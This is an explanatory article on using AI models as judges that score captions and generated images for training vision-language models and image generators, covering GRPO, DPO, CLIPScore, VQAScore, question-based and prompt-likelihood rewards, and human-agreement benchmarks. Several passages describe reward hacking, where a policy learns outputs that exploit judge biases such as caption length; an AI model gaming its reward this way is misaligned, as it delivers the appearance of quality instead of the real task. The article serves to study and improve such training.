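# Model judges as a source of reward in multimodal AI training

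## What a model judge is and where it enters training

A model judge is an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of another model in place of a human rater. When the outputs involve images, the judge has to take in both images and text. Developers use such judges to train image generators and vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also accept images as input. Some papers call VLMs multimodal large language models (MLLMs).

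The model in training, known as the policy, is given a photo of a dog jumping for a red frisbee on a beach. It samples two captions: "A brown dog leaps for a red frisbee on a beach" and "A dog chases a ball across a park." The judge receives the photo and both captions and picks the first. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make the first caption more likely and the second less likely. No person has looked at the photo. If the judge had picked the second caption, the same algorithm would have made that caption more likely and the first less likely.

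### Why images need judges

Developers often don't need a judge for arithmetic and code. A program can compare the final answer with the known one, or run the tests, and use the result as the reward. Some questions about images, such as how many chairs a room contains, can be checked the same way, but most captions and pictures can't. A photo has many correct captions that share few words, so word overlap with a reference caption is a poor measure of whether a caption is right.

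Some methods test captions automatically. In *CapRL* (2025), a language model that cannot see the image answers questions about it from the caption alone. If the question is what color the frisbee is, the model finds "red frisbee" in the caption and answers "red", which a program can check. But the reward reflects only what the questions cover, so the policy loses no reward for a false detail outside them.

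Human labels, the obvious alternative to a model judge, are slow and expensive to collect. This is a bigger problem in training than in ordinary evaluation because the policy keeps producing new captions. A run that samples eight captions for each of 10,000 photos needs 80,000 verdicts on captions that did not exist before the run began.

The precedent for using a model as a judge is a text-only study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had six chatbots answer 80 open-ended, two-turn questions, then had 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

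That result did a lot to make model judges respectable, but it excluded ties and verdicts that flipped when the answers changed places, which together made up more than a third of the first-turn votes. With those votes included, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two chatbots, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. A policy in training mostly produces closely matched pairs, since both captions come from the same model.

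Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was weak at grading mathematics. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. In one, the answer it was grading misled it on an elementary problem that it solved correctly when asked separately. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and included its solution in the judging prompt as a reference, it failed in 3 of 20 trials.

### What the judge sees

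A caption judge sees the image and the caption, and often a reference caption too. In *VCap* (2026), the judge is a frozen reward model, whose weights stay fixed while the policy learns. Its instructions treat the image as the ground truth and the reference caption as auxiliary context. It returns a short analysis of the problems it has confirmed and three whole-number scores from 0 to 10, for correctness, completeness and text quality. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses the reference caption to find details to check. It lists the visual differences between the two captions, such as frisbee versus ball for the dog photo, then verifies each against the image and records errors in either caption.

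A judge of answers about images sees the image, the question and one or more answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of such judges built from 4,414 pairs of images and instructions, on subjects including charts, mathematics and text reading. The judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, chose between two answers with a tie allowed, or ranked a whole batch.

When a model generates images, the judge evaluates the picture against the text prompt. It is given the prompt and the new image, plus the original image if the task was an edit. It has to check that the picture contains what the prompt asked for and that it looks right, for example that hands have five fingers, even though prompts rarely mention this second requirement.

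A pointwise judge scores one output alone, and a pairwise judge chooses between two. Eight captions need eight pointwise calls to the judge but form 28 different pairs to compare. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise scores can miss subtle differences and may shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

### Four uses of a verdict

**Filtering data.** The judge scores a pool of captioned images, and the developer trains only on those that score above a threshold. Captions are a core part of VLM pre-training data, so flaws the filter misses carry over to models whose outputs the judge never scored.

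In **best-of-N** sampling, the policy produces N outputs and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but takes N times as much compute for generation. The highest score is also more likely than the others to be an overestimate, so best-of-N selects for outputs the judge overrates as well as for good ones. The developer can then fine-tune the policy on the selected outputs, a method known as rejection sampling, which trains some of the improvement into the weights.

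**Online reinforcement learning.** Here the judge scores fresh outputs throughout training, and each round of scores changes the policy that produces the next round. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy samples a group of G captions for one photo, the judge gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each caption receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

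Scores of 9, 3, 3 and 1 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 (dividing by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025)), so the advantages are about +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. The update makes captions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of any one word.

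This arithmetic determines which of the judge's errors matter. If the judge scores every caption two points too high, subtracting the group mean removes the error. If it gives every caption in the group the same score, those scores provide no training signal. But dividing by the standard deviation can give noise in the judge's scores for near-identical captions the same weight as a clear preference. Two captions with scores of 9 and 1 get advantages of +1 and −1, and so do two captions with scores of 8.1 and 7.9.

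Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the same bias for questions with right and wrong answers, where groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong get extra weight. One remedy is to skip dividing by the group's standard deviation. *FLORA* (2026), a suite of models for processing robotics data, trains its captioner on scores with only the group mean subtracted. Lambert points out that skipping the division weakens the signal from hard prompts where only one sample in the group succeeds.

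Online training usually comes with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $\pi_\theta$ the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, and $\beta$ the price of moving away from it. For a single caption, the charge is $\beta$ times the gap between its log-probability now and its log-probability under the frozen copy. If the judge gives a caption 8 points, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the log-probability has risen from −50 to −40, the charge is 1 and the caption is worth 7. Many implementations subtract the charge from the reward in this way, while standard GRPO puts the penalty in the training loss instead.

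The penalty is there because a judge is reliable only on outputs similar to those it was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the penalty's main purpose, along with keeping outputs varied. A policy that drifts far enough will produce text that scores well for reasons other than quality, which is called reward hacking. In captioning, this can be as simple as exploiting a judge's bias toward long or short captions, as *CapRL++* (2026) notes.

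**Preference pairs.** The judge compares two outputs for the same input, and the developer stores the pair with a label for the winner. Turning such labels into numbers takes a model of how choices relate to quality, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each output a hidden score $r$ and sets the probability that A beats B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

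If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A wins about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, so the pairs determine the differences between scores but not their absolute level. A developer can train a network, called a reward model, to output the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, and then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out that separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective with the KL penalty, whose ideal solution has a known form: the reference model's probabilities, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to one. Solving that equation for $r$ gives

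$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, since it sums over every possible output. But it depends only on the input, so two captions of one photo share it, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores. The term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$:

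$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as in Bradley-Terry. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the winner's log-probability by 5 and lowers the loser's by 5, the bracket becomes 1, the implied probability of the recorded choice rises to 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get the most weight in the update.

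Basic DPO uses the judge only once, before training, which saves compute. It also prevents the policy from learning to exploit new weaknesses in the judge during training, although any errors already in the labels remain. But the pairs contain captions from an earlier model, so they become less representative of the policy's own captions as it trains. Both DPO and GRPO also assume that the probability of an output is easy to compute. This is true for captions, but image generators that remove noise step by step need adapted versions of these methods.

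### From similarity scores to trained critics

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first widely used automatic judge of images and text, though only in a loose sense. It is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained so that matching images and captions get similar vectors. The similarity of the two vectors measures how well a caption fits an image, and researchers soon used it to grade both captions and generated images. This score comes without reasons, and it measures fit rather than what people like. By 2023 several groups had collected people's choices between images generated from the same prompt and trained scorers such as ImageReward and PickScore on them. In the same year text-only judges such as GPT-4 became a standard way to grade chatbots, and unlike the scorers, they gave a written explanation with the verdict.

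From late 2023, researchers extended that approach to images using GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts them. When Chen and colleagues tested it alongside ten other models, its judgments agreed most closely with people's, and the models as a group were better at choosing between two answers than at scoring one. Researchers then began to train open VLMs as judges, including critics, which write an assessment along with a score or preference. Researchers still dispute whether writing an assessment improves a model's judgments, and most of the evidence comes from text. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of his book, finds that judges that generate text tend to score lower than conventional reward models on the benchmarks built to test them. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, report that judges that generate text generalize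 better to unfamiliar data. These findings can both be true, but generalization may matter more for training, because a policy under optimization keeps producing outputs its judge has not seen before.

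## How a judge turns an image and a text into a reward

Training an image generator by reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for every image. Developers have six main ways to get that score from a model that takes in images and text, and some mistakes that change the score under one method barely change it under another. For example, a generator given the prompt "two cats beside a red guitar" might return one image with five cats beside a red guitar and a second that is identical except that it shows two cats. The scores below for these two images are invented to show how each method works.

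### Similarity between two vectors

The simplest score is the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the prompt. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed this as a way to grade captions without reference captions. For a text vector $c$ and an image vector $v$,

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v), 0)$$

Multiplying by 2.5 only stretches the range of scores, since the observed cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4. The version of CLIP used here takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into a 7 by 7 grid and outputs 512 numbers. Scoring takes very little compute, and one consumer GPU scored about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute.

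CLIP computes the image and text vectors separately, and the score depends only on those two vectors. They mostly preserve which objects are present. Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on captions with one noun swapped for a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and it ranked the true caption higher 87% of the time.

CLIPScore mostly loses information about number and arrangement. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) tested scoring methods on Winoground, where each item has two images and two captions and a method earns the point only by pairing all of them correctly. Random scores would earn 16.7%. CLIPScore earned 7.8%, both overall and on the items that involve counting. A method can fall below chance by favoring the same image for both captions.

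So the five-cat image might get a cosine similarity of 0.31 and the two-cat image 0.32, for CLIPScores of 0.775 and 0.80. The five-cat image could easily score higher instead, because an image full of cats matches the word "cats" well. Leaving out the guitar would lower the score far more.

The absolute score is also hard to interpret. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is low for a realistic image and high for pixel art. A developer who filters images with a single threshold will therefore select partly by style. This affects GRPO less, because it compares images made from the same prompt, which usually share a style.

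### Scorers trained on people's choices

PickScore, ImageReward and the Human Preference Score (HPS) series adapt this kind of model to predict which image people will choose. PickScore and HPSv2 fine-tune CLIP itself (Hong, Kao and colleagues, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). ImageReward builds on BLIP, another image-text model, and lets features of the text and the image interact before it computes a score. These models are usually trained with a loss based on the Bradley-Terry model. Each again outputs a single number, which takes little compute because the models are small.

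Later scorers, including HPSv3, start from a VLM and attach a scoring head, a small network that maps the VLM's internal state to a number. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called LLaVA-Reward, built on a VLM with 4.2 billion parameters. In most VLMs the image tokens come before the text, so the text cannot affect how the model processes the image. LLaVA-Reward's head therefore combines the final internal state with image features from an early stage. On a benchmark of image pairs, this raised accuracy at picking the image with fewer visual defects from 87.3% to 91.1%, but lowered accuracy at picking the image that better matches the prompt from 68.2% to 66.1%.

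The weakness of these scorers comes from their training data, which records the image a person picked but not whether the number of cats or the lighting decided the choice. If the five-cat image is more striking, it might score 1.3 against 1.1 for the correct one, which under Bradley-Terry means a 55% chance that a person would choose it. That prediction may be accurate, but using the score as a reward trains the generator to ignore the count.

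Lin and colleagues found that all three scorers did worse than chance on Winoground, with ImageReward at 12.8%, PickScore at 6.8% and HPSv2 at 4.0%. They did better on simpler prompts. On DrawBench, where people had marked whether each image matched its prompt, PickScore scored 72.3 and CLIPScore 49.1, where chance is 50. On another dataset, COCO-T2I, PickScore did slightly worse than CLIPScore.

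### A VLM that writes its verdict

A developer can also give a VLM the prompt, the image and instructions, and have it write a score or name the better of two images. According to Zhou and colleagues, VIEScore has a GPT-4 model assign several sub-scores for consistency with the prompt and for image quality. This method is the most flexible because the developer can change the criteria just by editing the instructions. The judge can also write out its reasons for the developer to check.

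For the five-cat image, the judge might write that there are too many cats and score it 3 out of 5, while giving the correct two-cat image a 5. In a pairwise comparison, it would choose the two-cat image for the same reason. But if it miscounts or doesn't count at all, both images get a 5. Even a judge that counts correctly has only five possible scores for a whole group of images, so many of them will tie.

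This method is also slow, because the judge has to process the instructions and then write its answer one token at a time. *VCap* trains its captioner on this kind of written score, so Zhou and colleagues' claim that detailed rule prompts are impractical for reinforcement learning now looks too pessimistic, at least for captions.

### The probability of "yes"

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. VQAScore, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses this probability directly. It turns the prompt $t$ into a question $q(t)$, here "Does this figure show 'two cats beside a red guitar'? Please answer yes or no." The score for image $i$ is

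$$\text{VQAScore}(i, t) = P(\text{“Yes”} \mid i, q(t))$$

This takes one pass through the model, with no written answer, and keeps information that a written answer would lose. A VLM that would answer "yes" for both cat images might assign probabilities of 0.91 to the correct one and 0.62 to the one with five cats.

How well this works for counting depends on the VLM. Lin and colleagues trained their own VLM, CLIP-FlanT5, which scored 54.9% on Winoground's counting items. Two existing VLMs, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, scored 37.3% and 29.4% with the same formula. The researchers partly credit CLIP-FlanT5's design, which processes the image and question together so that each can affect the other. But CLIP-FlanT5 also uses a different language model from LLaVA-1.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the design's effect. On all of Winoground, CLIP-FlanT5 scored 46.0%, ahead of two methods that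 had GPT-4V write a score (36.3% and 34.5%) but far behind people, who scored 85.5%.

The main drawback is that the judge gives a single score for the entire prompt, so a 0.62 could result from either too many cats or a blue guitar. The score also reflects only what the question asks, so a cat with five legs may not lower it.

Developers can change the question. Hong and colleagues ask a VLM whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts and use as the reward the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The division removes the effect of any probability the model gives to other words. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) show the judge two images, ask whether the second is better, and use the probability of "yes".

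The same idea can make the five-point scale more precise. Q-Align, another method that Zhou and colleagues describe, averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge assigns a probability of 20% to a rating of 3, 50% to 4 and 30% to 5, the score is 4.1, whereas a written answer would be 4.

### Splitting the prompt into questions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, divide the prompt into parts and check each one. A language model, GPT-3 in their case, extracts the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each. For "three" in "a photo of three dogs", these are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", the second with 1, 2, 3 and 4 as choices. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the method drops those on which the two disagree. Then a model that answers questions about images takes the rest, an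 average of 6.3 per prompt in their benchmark. The score is the share it gets right:

$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{\text{questions answered as the prompt implies}}{\text{questions asked}}$$

If the choices for "how many cats are there?" also stop at 4, the correct answer for the five-cat image isn't on the list. The image then loses the point only if the model picks a number other than 2.

Cho and colleagues found other problems with such questions. Some cover two facts at once, such as "is there a blue motorcycle?", so a "no" is ambiguous. Duplicate questions give one part of the prompt extra weight. The answering model can also give inconsistent answers, such as "no" to whether there is a motorcycle and then "yes" to whether the motorcycle is blue.

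Davidsonian Scene Graph breaks the prompt into the smallest facts that an image can confirm or refute, and asks one yes-or-no question about each. It records which questions depend on which, so if the answer to "is there a guitar?" is no, it skips "is the guitar red?" Experts who checked the questions for 30 prompts found that 96.5% covered a single fact and 97.5% were unique, compared with 78.5% and 65.4% for TIFA.

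For the cat prompt, the questions might be:

- Are there cats?
- Are there two cats?
- Is there a guitar?
- Is the guitar red?
- Are the cats beside the guitar?

The five-cat image fails the second question and scores 0.8. Unlike the earlier scores, this one can be traced to a specific error. But an image with one cat, fifty cats, or two cats and a blue guitar would also score 0.8. A generator that improves from fifty cats to three therefore gets no increase in reward.

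Both stages can go wrong. The model that Hu and colleagues recommend for answering questions gave the same answers as people 84.5% of the time. Fewer than a quarter of the points that images lost were due to errors by the answering model.

The questions are a bigger problem for complicated prompts. For "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", Lin and colleagues report that Davidsonian Scene Graph generated the question "is the someone talking on the phone?", which doesn't help determine who is angry. LLaVA-1.5 also wrongly answered "yes" to 80% of the Winoground questions whose correct answer was "no". It scored 15.5% on Winoground with Davidsonian Scene Graph and 29.8% with VQAScore, which uses the model's probability of answering "yes" to a single question.

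### Reading the prompt back from the image

The newest of the six methods, SpectraReward, asks the judge no question at all. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, give a frozen VLM the generated image and measure how well it predicts the original prompt. The VLM receives the prompt's true words so far and assigns a probability to the next one, and this repeats along the whole prompt. Because the words are already known, one pass through the model covers them all. For a prompt $x$ of $T$ tokens and an image $y$, the reward is the average log-probability:

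$$R(x, y) = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}, y)$$

The sum starts from the second token. If the first is a marker for the start of the text and each word is one token, all six words of the cat prompt count. Their log-probabilities might look like this (illustrative numbers):

| Image | two | cats | beside | a | red | guitar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
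| Two cats | −1.5 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.90 |
| Five cats | −3.9 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −1.30 |

Huang and colleagues ran nearly this test. They scored images of two cats and of five against a prompt for two. The images of five scored lower, mostly because the word "Two" became less likely. When they replaced a guitar with a chair, the word "guitar" became much less likely. These results are encouraging, but they tested each kind of error on only four pairs of images, made to differ in that respect.

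An obvious worry is that some words are easy to predict without any image. In the table, "beside" is less likely than "cats" even though both images show it correctly. A prompt full of unusual words will score badly however good the picture is. GRPO removes this problem. Split the reward for image $y_i$ into what the VLM would assign from the text alone and what the image adds:

$$R(x, y_i) = \underbrace{\frac{\log p(x)}{T-1}}_{\text{same for every image}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T-1}\log\frac{p(x \mid y_i)}{p(x)}}_{\text{depends on the image}}$$

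Here $p(x)$ is the product of the token probabilities without the image, and $p(x \mid y_i)$ is the product with it. Every image in a GRPO group has the same prompt, so the first term is the same for all of them and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Suppose the text-only average for the cat prompt is −4. Subtracting it would change the rewards from −0.90 and −1.30 to 3.10 and 2.70, but the gap would still be 0.40 and the advantages would be the same.

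The cancellation depends on comparing images for the same prompt. A developer who used the raw score to filter a mixed collection would still favor images with predictable captions. Even among images for the same prompt, a word that the text makes nearly certain carries almost no information about the image. For example, "legs" is easy to predict after "a spider with eight", whatever the picture shows.

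Another problem is that a long prompt makes a single error harder to detect, because the reward is an average over tokens. If an image has the wrong number of cats, one token's log-probability falls by 2.4, which lowers the average by 0.40 over six tokens but only 0.04 over sixty. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo this shrinkage if the images differed in nothing else, but the other tokens' log-probabilities also vary from image to image. If each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the noise in the average is about 0.12 for six tokens and 0.04 for sixty. The error's effect is therefore more than three times as large as the noise with six tokens, but about equal to it with sixty.

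Huang and colleagues tried to correct for this by normalizing each token's score before averaging. One version raised the result on the long prompts of TIIF-Bench, which tests how well generators follow instructions, from 84.3 to 85.1. But it lowered the result on GenEval, which checks objects, counts, colors and positions, from 89.5 to 88.4. Another version, which put every token on the same scale, lowered the long-prompt result to 82.1, and the researchers kept the plain average.

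They also compared three ways of getting a reward from a VLM by using each to train BAGEL, a model that both understands and generates images. BAGEL scored 84.0 on GenEval before the training. Training on written scores from 1 to 5 lowered that to 77.7, and training on the probability of "yes" left it at 83.1. The prompt-likelihood reward, with BAGEL's own image-understanding branch as the judge, raised it to 89.5 and raised the score on counting items from 74.1 to 84.4. This is good evidence that how a developer extracts a score matters, but the comparison covers only one generator, and a VLM that is better at grading might write more useful scores. In other experiments in the paper, a larger judge did not always train a better generator.

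Prompt likelihood also misses anything the prompt leaves unsaid. Huang and colleagues give the example of "hot coffee", which implies steam without mentioning it. They note that the reward doesn't directly address aesthetics or safety, and suggest combining it with other reward models.

### Granularity, cost and gradients

| Method | Granularity | Cost per image | Gradients to the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
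| CLIP similarity | One continuous number for the whole image | Lowest: two small encoders | Yes |
| Scorer trained on choices | One continuous number, mixing prompt match and appeal | Low with CLIP or BLIP, higher with a VLM | Yes |
| Written score or verdict | A few levels or a winner, with reasons if requested | High: long instructions and a written answer | No |
| Probability of "yes" | One continuous number for the question | One VLM pass | Yes |
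| Questions about the prompt | One verdict per fact, but a coarse total | Several VLM answers, plus writing the questions once per prompt | No |
| Prompt likelihood | One number per token, averaged into a continuous score | One VLM pass | Yes |

Scoring time adds up quickly in online training. Huang and colleagues used 32 prompts per training step and 16 images per prompt, so each step required scoring 512 images. At the speed Hessel and colleagues reported, CLIPScore would take about 8 seconds per step. Hu and colleagues measured 1.6 seconds per image for TIFA without batching, which comes to nearly 14 minutes per step on one GPU. Over the run's 380 steps, scoring would take less than an hour with CLIPScore and about three and a half days with TIFA. Hessel's and Hu's groups used different hardware, and developers can spread the work over many GPUs, but the gap is large enough to affect which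 judges they can use.

The last column matters for how a developer trains the generator. In four of the methods, the score is a smooth function of the image's pixels, so the developer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the score. This information, the gradient, can be passed back through the judge to update the generator's weights. ImageReward introduced Reward Feedback Learning, a training method that does this, and Wu and colleagues apply it to the probability of "yes". A written score of 3 or a count of correct answers usually stays the same when the pixels change slightly, so it gives no useful gradient.

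GRPO needs only the judge's scores, not their gradients, so it can use any of the six methods. But it gets one number per image, while a gradient shows how changing each pixel would affect the score. Hong and colleagues cite a hypothesis from earlier work on reinforcement learning for image generators that this extra detail may make a judge easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues use reinforcement learning even though their score is differentiable, which avoids the memory needed to run gradients back through a judge with up to 235 billion parameters.

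## How often judges agree with people

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on the same outputs. On difficult pairs of generated images, the best general-purpose models pick the same image as people about three-quarters of the time, while some older scorers do barely better than chance. These figures depend heavily on which pairs the researchers keep. In one benchmark, keeping only hard pairs lowered the best judge's accuracy by roughly 30 points.

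### Measures of agreement

The most common measure is pair accuracy, the share of output pairs on which the judge picks the one people preferred. Random guessing scores 50%, or about 33% if a tie counts as a third verdict.

For scores, researchers often use the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If people give four captions 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though each of the judge's scores is a point too high. The mean absolute error, the average gap between the judge's scores and people's, is 1. A constant error like this doesn't affect GRPO, so correlation is usually the more relevant measure for training. But a correlation across many photos can be high just because some photos are harder to caption than others, and GRPO uses only the differences between captions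 of the same photo.

For rankings, one measure is the distance between the judge's order and the human order, which is the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the number of outputs. If people rank four captions ABCD and the judge ranks them BACD, it takes two edits, so the distance is 0.5. Identical rankings have a distance of 0.

People also disagree with each other, so many benchmarks use the majority vote of three annotators as the correct answer. If that vote differs from what most people would choose on 10% of pairs, a judge that always matched most people would score only 90%. Some researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

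$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their kappa is 0.70.

### Choosing, scoring and ranking

In 2024, Chen and colleagues compared model judges with six people, all from among the paper's authors. GPT-4V, the best judge they tested, agreed with people on 77% of pairs when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included. Its scores correlated with people's at only 0.49, and its rankings had an average distance of 0.36 from theirs. Gemini's scores had a lower correlation, 0.30, mainly because it gave most answers about 4 out of 5. The researchers concluded that these judges were close to people at choosing between two answers but far from them at scoring and ranking.

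The gap between choosing and scoring is smaller than these numbers suggest, because accuracy and correlation use different scales. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, they put a random pair in the same order with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.49 corresponds to about 66%, which is still below 77%. But leaving out ties also removes many of the closest pairs, which are the hardest to order.

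Agreement also depends on what the judge is evaluating. *Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five judges on 15 combinations of input and output, including video and audio. When comparing two answers about an image, GPT-4o agreed with people 73% of the time, but when comparing two images generated from text, it agreed only 52.5% of the time. Both figures include ties. It gave exactly the same score as people for 46.5% of answers about images and 28% of generated images. Pu and colleagues suggest that models are best at judging tasks they can do themselves.

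Giving the judge a checklist for each prompt had mixed effects. For generated images, it raised the share of Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores that exactly matched people's from 25% to 44.5%. But it cut GPT-4o's accuracy on pairwise comparisons from 52.5% to 10.5%, far below chance. Pu and colleagues report that when the criteria don't separate two outputs, judges often declare a tie, whereas people still pick the better one overall. A developer who adds a checklist to improve a judge's scores should therefore test its pairwise choices separately.

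### Benchmarks of difficult pairs

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) built *VL-RewardBench* to stay hard as models improved. They had four small VLMs judge pairs of answers from existing datasets and kept only the pairs that all four got wrong. Graduate students then removed pairs with wrong or ambiguous labels, which left 932. The researchers added 318 pairs on reasoning, with labels that GPT-4o drafted and people checked. On a sample of 100 pairs, agreement between annotators (kappa) averaged 0.70.

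Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest, averaging 62.5% over the benchmark's three categories, and GPT-4o scored 62.4%. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 33.9%, well below chance, but it was one of the four models used to select the pairs, so a low score was almost guaranteed. On randomly sampled pairs with the same mix of tasks, Gemini models scored above 95%.

The selection also weakens one of the paper's main conclusions. Li and colleagues argue that judges struggle more with basic perception than with reasoning, because error rates were higher for details such as whether an object is present. But the perception pairs had been filtered for small models' mistakes and the reasoning pairs had not, which could account for much of the difference.

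Scores on VL-RewardBench have since risen. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) lists GPT-5 at 75.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 70.5%. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports a trained reward model that beats GPT-4o's published accuracy of 65.8% over all pairs by 6.6 points.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a broader test of 5,211 pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored 72.0%, and GPT-4o scored 71.5%. Judges did much better on short answers to questions about images, where the top score was 87%, than on long captions and answers. In the category closest to caption training, where one long output was correct and the other contained a major error or omission, the best judge picked the correct one only 63.5% of the time.

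The overall score only partly measures agreement with people, because human annotators checked 2,421 of the pairs and the labels for the rest came from existing datasets. The researchers told the annotators to count only major errors and omissions, which raised the rate of unanimous verdicts on correctness from 61% to 75%. They also dropped comparisons where the three annotators gave three different verdicts or the majority called a tie.

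The benchmark is now too small to separate judges with similar scores. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* calculates that the benchmark would need 13 times as many pairs for the paper's own margin to reach two standard errors. It also attributes the results in the benchmark's bias category to answer length. The original scores in that category ranged from 20% to 94.5%, so the category noticeably affects the overall ranking.

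### Judging newer image generators

These two benchmarks cover only text answers. For generated images, MJ-Bench tests judges on prompt match, safety, quality and social bias, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025, tests judges on outputs from newer generators. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images from text, editing images, producing answers that mix text and images, and reasoning about images. The outputs come from 23 models and agents, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX.

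For the first three tasks, three paid annotators compared each pair without knowing which models had produced it, and their majority vote set the label. For reasoning, annotators checked answers one at a time. The preferred output has the right answer and reasoning in which none of the three found a major error. The other output has the wrong answer in 676 pairs. In the remaining 324, it has the right answer, but all three considered its reasoning seriously flawed.

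Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and both verdicts counted. A judge that always picks the first output therefore scores 50%. The results, as percentages of verdicts that matched the label, were:

| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
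| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 |
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | – | – | – |
| PickScore | 58.6 | – | – | – |
| VQAScore | 58.3 | – | – | – |
| HPSv2 | 54.7 | – | – | – |
| ImageReward | 54.0 | – | – | – |
| CLIPScore | 51.0 | – | – | – |

With 1,000 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so CLIPScore's 51.0% is indistinguishable from guessing. Hu and colleagues suggest that scorers trained on people's choices do poorly partly because their training images came from much older generators. They also conclude that GPT-4o, which many benchmarks still use as a judge, is no longer suitable for evaluating the newest models.

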